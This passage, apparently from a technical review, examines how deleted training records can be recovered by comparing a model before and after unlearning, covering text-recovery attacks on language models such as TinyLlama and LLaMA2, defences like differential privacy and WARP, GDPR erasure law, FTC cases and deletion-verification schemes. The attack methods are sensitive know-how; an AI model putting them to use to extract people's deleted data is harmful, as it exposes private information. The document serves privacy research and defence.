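Only the number 1 leaves a remainder of 2, so the true answer is 1, and the attacker learns that the secret data contains one of the numbers 1 and 2. With exact answers, the attacker could ask about each number separately. Noise hides a single number but not the pattern across many overlapping groups. The attacker has enough copies to ask n questions, and an earlier theorem of Dwork and Yekhanin shows that n well-chosen questions are enough to reconstruct almost all of the secret data unless the errors are at least of the order of √n. For 10,000 numbers, √n is 100, while one private answer at ε = 1 needs noise of only about 1.

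With n = 1,000, an attacker using this method would have to control 3 million fake records to expose 500 people. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues reduce that number by changing the task so that some records are blank markers, and the number of markers determines which batch of questions the algorithm must answer about the other records. One batch reveals little, but the attacker can force the algorithm through all the batches by deleting markers. If moving to the next batch took 30 deletions and there were 20 batches, the attacker would need 600 markers, however many people were in the data.

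They prove that an algorithm can perform this task once with differential privacy, but that any algorithm that stays accurate as the attacker deletes markers reveals almost the entire dataset. The number of markers must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. This version of the theorem uses an unusually large δ, so the privacy guarantee for the single answer is weaker than normal. With a smaller δ, the attacker needs more markers.

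The theorem shows that retraining does not always keep the retained records safe. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary models, because nobody trains a model whose purpose changes with the number of blank records. The Dual-View attack is better evidence of the risk in practice. It picked out retained images by comparing two versions of a classifier, although it only confirmed records that the attacker already had.

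### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition called *undeleted-safe*. It requires that someone who has only the first output and the contents of the deleted records be able to produce a convincing imitation of all the later outputs. If this holds, the later outputs reveal nothing more about the people whose records were not deleted.

The club's exact totals pass this test because anyone who knows the first total of 500 and Alice's gift of 70 can work out the new total of 430. The median fails because the first median of 30 and Alice's gift of 50 aren't enough to work out the new median of 20.

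The definition also allows a method that protects only the people who stay. Suppose the club adds noise to its first total and publishes 507 instead of 500. When Alice leaves, it subtracts her exact gift and publishes 437. The same noise still protects Bob, and the error doesn't grow however many people leave. But Alice gets no protection, because anyone who sees both totals can subtract 437 from 507 and learn that she gave 70.

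Cohen, Kohen and colleagues deliberately accept this risk, arguing that Alice should be free to delete her data even if doing so puts her at risk, provided she makes an informed decision. That is reasonable in principle, but she would need to know who still has the old model and what they could do with it, and even the model's owner may not know. Their definition does not require deletion to protect the person who asks for it, which is what most people who ask would care about.

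### Requiring consistency and privacy together

In September 2026, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* requiring both retraining and privacy, as separate conditions. They regard retraining as a way to keep the outputs consistent with the current data, which does not limit how much those outputs reveal.

Their consistency requirement, called *retroactivity*, is that if two histories have the same surviving data from some point onwards, all the outputs from then on must have the same joint distribution. For example, the outputs after Alice leaves must have the same joint distribution as if she had never joined. This is stricter than checking each output separately, so the tilted coin flips would fail.

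Their privacy requirement, which covers Bob as well as Alice, applies differential privacy to the whole sequence of outputs, including those from before the deletion. Adding or removing a single event, such as one person joining or leaving, may change the probability of any sequence by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small δ. Alice's joining and leaving are two events, so the limit for her whole history is about 2ε.

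Recomputing each total with fresh noise would satisfy retroactivity, but the privacy loss would add up with every release. Reusing the same noise would let an observer cancel it by subtracting one total from another. Kaplan and colleagues show that an established method, the *tree mechanism*, avoids both problems for totals and similar statistics.

The tree mechanism divides the series of releases into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives each block its own fixed noise. Each release is the true current total plus the noise of the blocks that together cover all releases so far. Release 6 uses the noise for the blocks covering releases 1–4 and 5–6, and release 7 adds the noise for a block containing only release 7. Subtracting release 6 from release 7 cancels the shared noise but leaves the noise for that last block, which hides the change in the total. None of the noise depends on the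 data, so it contains no information about people who have left.

With 1,024 releases, each total includes at most 11 noise terms. For a simple count, each term has to be 22 times as large as the noise for a single release, so the combined noise from 11 terms is about 73 times as large (22 × √11). Adding fresh noise to every release instead would require noise 1,024 times as large under the simplest accounting.

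Kaplan and colleagues show that requiring retroactivity as well as privacy adds almost no error for totals, histograms and some existing clustering methods. It can add more for other tasks, such as counting how many different values the data contains. A private algorithm can do this accurately when values rarely appear and disappear, by tracking how often they do and adding only as much noise as necessary. A retroactive algorithm can't use that record, because it includes events that deletions have since erased. Kaplan and colleagues prove that its error must grow at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of releases, even if nobody ever deletes anything. It is not yet known whether retroactivity also makes the worst case harder.

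The paper doesn't apply the definition to training neural networks. It does give a general method that adds extra noise to any accurate private algorithm with numerical outputs. However, the method guarantees approximate consistency only for each output separately, and the guarantee weakens for longer runs of outputs. It is an open question whether a large model could meet both requirements and still be useful.

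## What can a model provider do to prevent recovery?

A provider can limit recovery most reliably by training the original model with differential privacy. It can also destroy its own copies of the original model, but other people may have copies too. Most other measures begin only when a deletion request arrives. They can obscure the difference between the original and updated models, but they don't change the original, so they can't protect data that can be recovered from it alone.

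### Adding noise

Neural networks are usually trained with differential privacy using *DP-SGD*. At each training step, the provider shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The shortening restricts how far one record can move the parameters, and the noise hides movements of that size.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on news sentences without noise, then removed a tenth of the data and retrained it with noise added at every step. More noise made the attack weaker. Above a noise scale of 0.4, an attacker with both models did little better than one with only the pre-deletion model. But with that much noise, the updated model was barely better on the retained texts than Phi-1.5 had been before fine-tuning.

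Adding even more noise to the updated model wouldn't have helped, because an attacker can always ignore it and use the model from before the deletion. To reduce what that earlier model reveals, the owner has to limit each record's influence while training it, as differential privacy does.

*TRACE* added noise to an approximate update of TinyLlama. At the highest setting, the noise in each step was a fifth as long as the gradient. The attack then recovered an average of 40.6% of a deleted sentence's words in order, down from 87.5%. The unlearning also became weaker, as the updated model's perplexity on the deleted sentences fell from 20.2 to 16.3.

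This noise hardly changes the direction of the update. Even when the noise is 20% of the gradient's length, the noisy step has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the original gradient. The noise seems to work mainly by adding wrong tokens to the attacker's list of candidates, because it slightly changes every token's embedding, including those of tokens that weren't in the deleted texts. The researchers adapted the attack by keeping only the tokens whose embeddings had changed most. This worked well until the noise reached 15%, when only about 6% of the tokens on the list came from the deleted texts.

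An attacker could avoid the list by using the version of the attack that needs only token probabilities. That version recovered 60% of the words from TinyLlama after a different approximate update without noise, compared with 40.6% for the list-based attack at the highest noise setting. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the protection may be weaker than the 40.6% figure implies.

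Maheri and colleagues tested noisy unlearning on image classifiers they had trained without noise. The proofs for this method assume that the owner trained the original model with the same kind of noise and that the loss is simpler than a deep network's. In these tests, the privacy setting ε therefore controlled the amount of noise but did not guarantee privacy. Raising ε from 1 to 16 increased the updated model's accuracy from 68.2% to 79.8%, but it also increased the AUC of a membership inference attack on that model from 0.523 to 0.650.

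An ordinary approximate method with no noise did better than the ε = 16 version on both measures, with an accuracy of 80.8% and an AUC of 0.545. The noisy method's poor results must therefore come partly from how it unlearns, so they don't show the effect of noise alone.

### Mixing the deletion with other changes

Instead of adding random noise, the owner can make other changes to the model alongside the deletion. Hu and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning the model again after unlearning and before releasing it. *TRACE* tested this on LLaMA2-7B with up to 500 retained news sentences. Recovery fell as more sentences were used, because the extra training changed the embeddings of more tokens and gave the attacker a longer list to search. But the deleted sentences still had a higher perplexity in the updated model than in the stale one, so an attacker with more computing power could continue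 the search.

Adding new data during retraining did even less against the attack that continues a passage from its beginning. Wu and colleagues retrained Phi-1.5 on the retained news sentences plus texts about subjects such as economics, law and physics. Even when they added ten times as much text as they had deleted, which more than doubled the compute needed for retraining, recovery fell only slightly and stayed well above what an attacker could recover from the stale model alone. This is probably because the attacker asks both models to continue a particular news sentence, and training on physics texts has little effect on how either model does that.

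The owner can also wait and process several deletions together. This helps most with a linear model that makes a single prediction, such as a person's income. After a batch of ten deletions, the attacker can calculate only a weighted sum of ten people's features, which they usually can't separate. But if the attacker made nine of the ten requests, they know those nine records and can subtract their contributions. Batching protects text less well, since the attack in *TRACE* still recovered most of a batch of 128. The people who asked for deletion also have to wait, and their records stay in the live model until the owner processes the batch.

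In *gradient pruning*, the provider sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero at each unlearning step. In *TRACE*, pruning 99% of the entries reduced the share of words recovered only from 87.5% to 81.8%. It also prevented most of the unlearning: the updated model's perplexity on the deleted sentences was 2.3 with pruning, compared with 20.2 without it.

The attacker's list of tokens remained perfect throughout. Pruning can't add false tokens to the list, because the embeddings of tokens outside the deleted texts already had zero gradient. The largest entries, which pruning keeps, were evidently enough to identify every token in the deleted texts.

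### Disguising the change in the parameters

Many sets of parameters can give a neural network exactly the same outputs. WARP, the defence by Maheri and colleagues, uses this property to change the parameters in ways unrelated to the deleted record.

Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. If the provider multiplies the first weight by 4 and divides the second by 4, the weights become 8 and 0.75, and the same input still gives 6. An attacker who subtracts the old weights from the new ones gets 6 and −2.25, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. This rescaling also works with the most common kind of neuron, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

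Rescaling neurons at random without changing the model's outputs made the reconstructions of deleted ImageNet photographs less accurate, and it takes almost no computing time. But it can't stop an attacker who compares only outputs.

A second version of WARP also changes how the model treats the deleted images. For each layer, the owner finds the main patterns in the inputs that retained images produce, then allows only weight changes that have little effect on those patterns. Within that limit, the owner moves the parameters away from their old values and reduces the gradients of the deleted images, because the researchers had found that images with large gradients were easier to identify after unlearning.

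Tests of this version of WARP covered six approximate unlearning methods and used an attack that compares an image's gradients in the models before and after deletion to decide whether the image was deleted or never in the data. The results varied widely. With PGU, the attack's AUC fell from 0.659 to 0.533, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With BadTeacher, it fell only from 0.938 to 0.907. The paper's headline claim is that WARP removes up to 92% of the attacker's advantage over guessing when the attacker sees the parameters. That figure is for PGU, but the AUCs imply a reduction of about 79%.

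With WARP, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for one method and changed by less than half a point for the others. Unlearning took 27% longer on average, but a faster variant removed much of the extra time. The researchers haven't tested WARP on large language models.

They also tested the rescaling against an attacker who knows about it and searches for the scales and the deleted image together. When the attacker assumed the scales were close to 1, this attack did substantially better than one that ignored the rescaling. The advantage disappeared when the attacker allowed for a wide range of scales, like the one the owner uses.

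A simpler attack might work better. Suppose the deletion itself changed the first weight in the example from 2 to 2.1, and rescaling then made the weights 8.4 and 0.75. The attacker can rescale the neuron in both models so that its first weight is 1. The second weight is then 6 in the stale model and 6.3 in the updated one, which reveals the effect of the deletion. A real neuron has many incoming weights, but the attacker could set their combined length to 1 in the same way. This wouldn't undo the other version of WARP, which does more than rescale.

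### Compressing what the model learns

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, try to limit how much the model's outputs can reveal about any image. Their classifier has two parts. One turns the image into a short code with some randomness in it, and the other predicts the label from the code alone. Training minimises

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y),

where X is the image, Y is its label, Z is the code and I is mutual information. This rewards codes that say a lot about the label and little else about the image. A larger β means more compression. To delete an image, the owner trains the model further to remove information about that image from the code, while keeping the model's other behaviour close to what it was.

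The table compares no compression with the strongest setting, after the owner deleted nine images.

| Data and compression | Squared error of reconstructions | AUC of membership inference | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 231 | 0.674 | 97.5% |
| MNIST, β = 1 | 668 | 0.515 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR10, none | 1,174 | 0.821 | 84.8% |
| CIFAR10, β = 1 | 1,550 | 0.571 | 83.0% |

Compression made both attacks much weaker and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The attacks used the code itself, which contains at least as much information as the outputs, so the tests were demanding in that respect.

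Larger deletions reduce accuracy more. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues added hidden triggers to 6% of the CIFAR10 training images, then removed those images and used the triggers to check whether the unlearning worked. The updated model was 75.2% accurate, compared with 86.7% for a retrained one. This test used very little compression, so the effect of combining strong compression with a large deletion isn't clear.

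The theoretical argument for the defence applies only to images that are fed into the model. The model computes its outputs from the code, so its outputs for an image can't reveal more about that image than the code does. But an attacker trying to reconstruct a deleted image doesn't have it to feed in. They feed in their own images and compare the model's outputs before and after the deletion, and the argument doesn't limit what those differences reveal about the deleted image.

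The defence also leaves the deleted label exposed, as the researchers acknowledge, because the code has to contain the label for the classifier to work. Like differential privacy, the defence has to be part of the original training, so an owner can't add it to an existing model when a deletion request arrives.

### Restricting outputs and reducing memorisation

If attackers see only a model's outputs, the provider can give them less to compare. Chen and colleagues found that returning only the predicted label, without probabilities, weakened their attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tests this defense against TC-UMIA, the attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and unseen.

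The paper also tests differential privacy and *dropout*, which switches off a random set of neurons at each training step, making it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The researchers switched off 95% of the neurons in one part of the network. The target in the table is a small image classifier that the owner retrains after the deletion. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

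| Defence | Attack on CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy | Attack on CINIC-10 | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 55.6% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% | 34.9% | 40.1% |

A provider can return only labels without reducing accuracy, but the attack still works because the classifier has memorised its training data. It labels every training image correctly, but only 55.6% of new CINIC-10 images. An attacker can therefore classify an image as retained if both models label it correctly, deleted if only the stale model does, and unseen if the stale model gets it wrong.

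This rule is right about every retained image and about 44% of the deleted and unseen ones, which averages to 63%, almost exactly the 62.5% in the table. In a second test of the same defence, on CINIC-10, the attack scored 69.2%, so the results are uncertain by several points. In that test, showing only the highest probability or rounding the probabilities protected the records about as well as hiding the probabilities completely.

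Query-based attacks on language models need the probability of each token, so a provider can make them harder by returning only text. If the model samples its words at random, an attacker could still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers, they could estimate a probability of 10% to within about 3 percentage points. Doing this for every token in a passage would take many queries, especially for rare tokens. None of the studies of text recovery tested this.

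The paper recommends dropout as the best balance between privacy and accuracy. On CINIC-10, dropout worked better than returning only labels and lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point, but the attack was still right 58.4% of the time. On a small language model that classifies sentences, dropout lowered the attack's accuracy from 73.7% to 49.7% and the model's accuracy from 46.3% to 42.1%.

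Only differential privacy, applied to both models, brought the attack's performance close to random guessing. It also reduced the models' accuracy the most, by 18 to 21 points on CIFAR-10. These tests used very small models, and the loss might be different for larger ones.

The protection in these tests was also much stronger than the guarantee. With ε = 5, an attacker's odds can rise by a factor of up to 148, enough to raise a 1% suspicion to 60%. An owner who relies on the guarantee alone would need a smaller ε, which would probably reduce accuracy further. Accepting ε = 5 because TC-UMIA failed means assuming that nobody will find a much better attack.

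### Controlling the copies

Nobody can make the comparison without the stale model. *TRACE* recommends keeping as few old versions as possible and strictly limiting who can open them. A provider that needs an old version in case an update fails could delete it once the new one has proved reliable. It could also ensure that no staff member has access to both the stale and updated models, or to both the stale model and the retained records, since either combination can be enough to calculate a deleted record if the model is linear.

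These steps have little effect on accuracy and need little computing power, but they make it harder to undo mistakes and to check what an update did. They also work only for copies the provider controls, not for downloaded weights or saved answers. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who tried to extract data before the deletion may have kept the token probabilities for exactly the texts that interested them.

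Even after the pre-deletion model is public, the provider can keep the updated model's weights private or release new versions less often, which gives attackers less to compare. This protects only people whose records attackers can't recover from the pre-deletion model alone.

Even if a provider overwrites the old model immediately, an attacker may be able to work out from the updated model which category of data the provider deleted. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* assumes such an immediate overwrite and reports that its attacks can identify the deleted category on four image datasets. One attack requires a few training examples. The attacker copies most of the updated model, retrains the last layer on small sets of retained or unrelated data, and compares the resulting parameters with those of the updated model's own last layer. Another requires no data. The attacker generates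 a typical input for each category and looks for the one that produces an unusual response from the model.

Some recovery attacks work only when the provider deletes a whole category, which is much easier to notice than one missing record. If the provider deletes every picture of a horse, the model will stop recognising horses, and anyone with a few pictures of horses can check this. These attacks still matter in face recognition systems where each category is a person, because the missing category shows who asked for deletion. Retraining the model without the deleted data doesn't prevent this, since a model that was never trained on a category also fails to recognise it.

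### Proofs and adapted attacks

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once attackers learn about it and adapt. A defence is therefore better supported if it comes with a proof, or if researchers have tested it against an attack designed to get around it.

| Measure | When the owner must act | What a proof covers | Test against an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Before training the stale model | Any attack on the deleted record's content, within the limit set by ε, if the owner retrains afresh | Not needed for the guarantee |
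| Compressed codes | Before training the stale model | What the outputs reveal about an image that someone feeds in | No, Wang and colleagues leave this to future work |
| Dropout | Before training the stale model | Nothing | None reported |
| Noise only in the update | At deletion | Nothing | Yes, in *TRACE*, where the attacker filtered the list of tokens |
| Fine-tuning, unrelated data or gradient pruning | At deletion | Nothing | None reported, but existing attacks still worked |
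| WARP | At deletion | Reconstruction error, in a simplified statistical model of gradients | Yes, for the rescaling version, where the attacker searched for the scales |
| Labels only | Before attackers save any probabilities | Nothing | Yes, an attack that uses only labels |

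## What follows for the legal duty to erase and for proving that a deletion happened?

Under European law, a person's right to erasure can extend from the training dataset to the model if someone could realistically extract that person's data from it. Whether this includes extraction by comparing two versions of the model is unsettled. The same comparison can help show that a provider acted on a deletion request, but not that it destroyed the old model. An attacker can also run any test that an ordinary user can.

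### The right to erasure

The right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). People can require a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, to erase that data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the controller may no longer need the data, have used it unlawfully, or have relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for purposes such as free expression, some kinds of research, a legal obligation or a legal claim.

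A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants copies of it erased. Article 17 doesn't mention models, but if published weights count as personal data, the provider would have to try to notify organisations that use old downloads. It wouldn't have to recall those downloads. The notice could help an attacker, because people who have the old model would learn that Alice asked for deletion.

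### When a model contains personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which issues guidance to Europe's national regulators, concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, because its parameters may still contain information about people in the training data. Regulators have to decide case by case. A model built to provide data about the people it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's training data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant.

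Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. They must take into account the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any additional information a person might have. They may expect a public model to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can access. The EDPB notes that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Its examples of attacks include membership inference and reconstruction, but not comparing two versions of a model.

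France's regulator, the CNIL, builds on this opinion in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*. It says people can exercise their rights over both the training dataset and any model that isn't anonymous, but that solutions should be realistic and proportionate.

### Does the test cover someone with both versions?

The EDPB's criteria for anonymity don't specify whether additional information includes a second version of the model. Any answer is therefore an interpretation, but the term seems broad enough to include a second version. If both versions are public, they are easy to get, and for a linear model the calculation to recover deleted data takes a few lines of code.

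It is less obvious which of the two models would then contain Alice's data. The EDPB's test concerns people whose data the controller used to train the model. The provider trained the stale model on Alice's record, but retrained the updated model without it. The more natural reading is therefore that the stale model contains her data and the updated model is the additional information someone needs to extract it.

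On this reading, a model can stop being anonymous after its release. A regulator might reasonably have accepted the first version of a linear model as anonymous, because a single linear model can reveal very little about its training records. Publishing the second version would change that, because the two can then be compared. The second version no longer contains Alice's record, so the duty to erase would have to apply to copies of the first. Approximate unlearning complicates this, because the provider often uses her record to calculate the update, so the second version might contain her data too.

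The test also covers what the controller itself could do. A company that keeps a linear model from before the deletion, and either the updated model or the retained records, can often calculate the deleted record, so it would struggle to claim that the old model is anonymous. The argument is much weaker for a large neural network that the provider retrained from a random start, because nobody has shown that the comparison works there. A reconstructed record must also relate to an identifiable person, which a row of numbers without a name doesn't always do.

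### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can also order a controller to erase an entire model. The EDPB says that if a controller trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order it to erase the affected part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators can consider whether retraining would be enough.

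The best-known American case concerns Everalbum, which made a photo app called Ever. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those files, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads.

According to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), this appears to be the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete both improperly obtained data and what it had built with that data. The order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. The Harvard JOLT Digest reported that in earlier cases Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but neither had to give up its models.

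An order like this avoids the need to work out how much each record affected the model. An approximate update probably wouldn't comply with the order against Everalbum, since it starts from parameters that the users' data helped to shape. If the company destroys every copy and releases no replacement, nobody can compare the model before and after deletion. But the order can't remove copies that other people already have. If the company later releases a replacement trained without the data, those people can compare it with the old model, although the difference will combine the effects of many people's records.

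The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained open. On the same day in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. OkCupid had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition models.

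Reuters reported in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted 3 million OKCupid user photos. The company also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. It didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. The report gives no evidence of the deletions beyond the company's own statements.

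### Keeping old versions as records

Destroying the pre-deletion model protects the deleted record, but the provider may later need to show what that model did and how the deletion changed it. The EDPB expects controllers to document their risk assessments, their privacy measures, and who tested the model, how and with what results. If a regulator can't confirm that the measures worked, it can find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

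In France, the CNIL suggests using version control systems to track changes, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. These systems normally keep earlier versions, so they may also preserve what a person asked to have removed. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, providers can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once, but must give users the updated versions. They may also require users by contract to use only regularly updated versions. Any user who keeps the old version then has both models to compare, so the contract protects deleted records only if it also requires users to destroy their old copies.

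Most of the documents the EDPB describes are records about a model, not copies of it. A provider could keep the test reports and a *cryptographic hash* of the stale model, then destroy the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the code, but nobody can rebuild a model from its hash. If a copy turned up later, an investigator could use the hash to confirm which version it was. Without a copy, however, nobody could run new tests on the stale model or find out why it had rejected someone's loan application.

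If a court case depends on the old model's behaviour, Article 17's exception for legal claims may justify keeping a copy for as long as the case requires. The article has no exception for keeping a model in case an update fails. A provider might still argue that keeping the old model briefly, so that a bad update can be undone, is compatible with erasure "without undue delay", but that is also an interpretation.

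### Using the difference as evidence

Alice can't inspect the provider's training data, but she can query the model before and after her request. Wang, Liu and Tian (2025), in *TAPE*, propose a way to use the change in its answers to check the deletion. The user needs a small local dataset that includes the deleted record, and the check has four steps:

1. The user queries both versions with every local record and subtracts one set of answers from the other. With 250 images and ten categories, this gives 2,500 differences.
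2. For each local record, the user estimates what the model would be like without it. They do this by adding the record's gradient, divided by the number of retained records, to the trained parameters. Comparing this shadow model with the original gives a practice set of differences.
3. The user trains a neural network, the *reconstructor*, to turn each practice set into the record that caused it, then gives it the real differences.
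4. A second network, the *verifier*, decides whether the reconstruction matches the deleted record.

When a user deletes several records together, TAPE divides the total difference between the models before and after deletion among those records, according to their estimated influence. Without this step, reconstructions of several MNIST digits became much worse. TAPE also lets the user slightly alter the records beforehand so that deleting them has a larger effect.

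The table shows the results for single images after exact unlearning with SISA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Data | Cosine similarity to the deleted image | Deletions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 99.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.974 | 98.8% |
| CelebA | 0.977 | 97.6% |
| STL-10 | 0.175 | 84.0% |

The check took 0.5 to 2.5 minutes, while training the original models took 10 to 26 minutes. An older method, which requires the user to add marked images before training, couldn't confirm the deletion of any ordinary image.

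These results are weaker evidence than they look. On STL-10, the verifier confirmed 84% of deletions even though the reconstructions barely resembled the images, so it must have relied on something other than a close likeness. The score counts only correct confirmations, so a verifier that always answered yes would get 100%.

The reconstructor's training data includes the deleted image, because that image is in the user's local dataset. This is reasonable for a user who is checking their own record, but it means a similarity of 0.97 doesn't show that a stranger could reconstruct the image. The second step is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the user needs only black-box access, because calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, or at least a close imitation of the model.

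### Recovering images from each version

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, instead give both sets of parameters to a trusted third party, which tries to recover training images from each version separately rather than from the difference between them. It then checks whether any recovered image resembles the deleted one. If it finds a match before the deletion but not after, it concludes that the provider deleted the image. If it finds a match in both versions, it concludes that the provider didn't.

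The recovery method relies on a mathematical result about certain neural networks. When such a network trains for long enough, its parameters approach a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples closest to the boundary between categories. The third party searches for images and weights that would produce this sum, then refines the images. Examples far from the boundary have a weight of zero, so this search cannot recover them.

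Xu and colleagues tested the scheme with full retraining. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original images and the recovered ones.

| Data | Deleted images, before | Deleted images, after | Retained images, before | Retained images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
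| SVHN | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Similarity fell sharply for the deleted images and hardly changed for the others. Simpler tests did not detect the deletion. On MNIST, for example, a membership inference attack identified 66% of the deleted images as training data both before and after retraining.

The scheme can also detect traces of deleted data left in the updated model, because it examines that model separately. Xu and colleagues tried an approximate deletion method that fine-tunes a model on the unwanted images with random labels. Afterwards they could recover more of those images than before, probably because the model had trained on them again.

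The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. Xu and colleagues consider an image with an SSIM of 0.15 partly recognisable, and about 255 MNIST training images reached that level. But the deleted images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN averaged more than 0.15 even after full retraining. An auditor who used that cutoff everywhere could accuse an honest provider of ignoring a deletion request. A stricter cutoff would leave fewer images that the scheme can check.

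### What a dishonest provider could fake

Wang, Liu and Tian assume that a provider might skip the deletion but wouldn't forge one, because forging takes effort and brings no benefit. This seems too optimistic, because a provider could take the same gradient step that TAPE uses to build its shadow models, which requires far less computing than retraining. That step would produce the kind of difference that the reconstructor has learned to recognise, even if Alice's record could still be extracted from the updated model. A close reconstruction is therefore evidence that the provider did something to her record, but not that it removed the record completely.

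The provider could also give Alice the updated model and everyone else the old one. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, it could send the third party a model it doesn't use. The third party could catch this by querying the live service from accounts the provider can't recognise and checking that the model gives the same answers.

A subtler trick would be to rescale the neurons, as the WARP defence does. This leaves every output unchanged, but the parameters would no longer match the weighted sum of gradients, so the recovery might fail and make the image seem deleted. Xu and colleagues tested their scheme against pruning and fine-tuning, but not against rescaling. An auditor who also queried both versions would notice that their outputs were identical.

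None of these tests can show that the provider destroyed the stale model. They examine the updated model, and even if the deletion there was perfect, a forgotten copy of the stale model could remain on a backup server. To verify that the stale model was destroyed, a regulator still has to rely on inspections, access logs and statements like Clarifai's.

### Can auditors see more than attackers?

If Alice can confirm her deletion by querying both versions of the model, anyone else who has her record and both sets of answers can use the same test as a deletion inference attack.

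Differential privacy makes it harder both to recover a deleted record and to check whether it was deleted. If a provider secretly retrains with Alice's record still in the data but uses a strong privacy setting, no test of the new model can detect the record much more reliably than guessing. The model then poses little privacy risk to Alice, but she also has almost no way to prove that the provider ignored her request.

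To get around this, the auditor needs evidence that attackers don't have. One option is to let the auditor examine both versions on the provider's computers and report only whether the deletion passed. The provider would keep the stale model until the audit ended and then destroy it, which delays its destruction. This option also still requires trust in the auditor, who may recover other people's images while looking for Alice's.

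Another option doesn't need the stale model, so the provider could destroy it immediately. The provider could record the dataset, software and random seed used for retraining. An auditor could then check that Alice's record isn't in the dataset, repeat the training and see whether it produces the same parameters. This would be much stronger evidence of exact unlearning than a reconstructed image. But the auditor would need access to everyone else's records, and repeating the training takes as much computation as the original retraining. The check also works only if the provider has removed all randomness from the process, including small differences between computers.

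Neither option helps if the old weights are already public and the provider releases the updated ones too.
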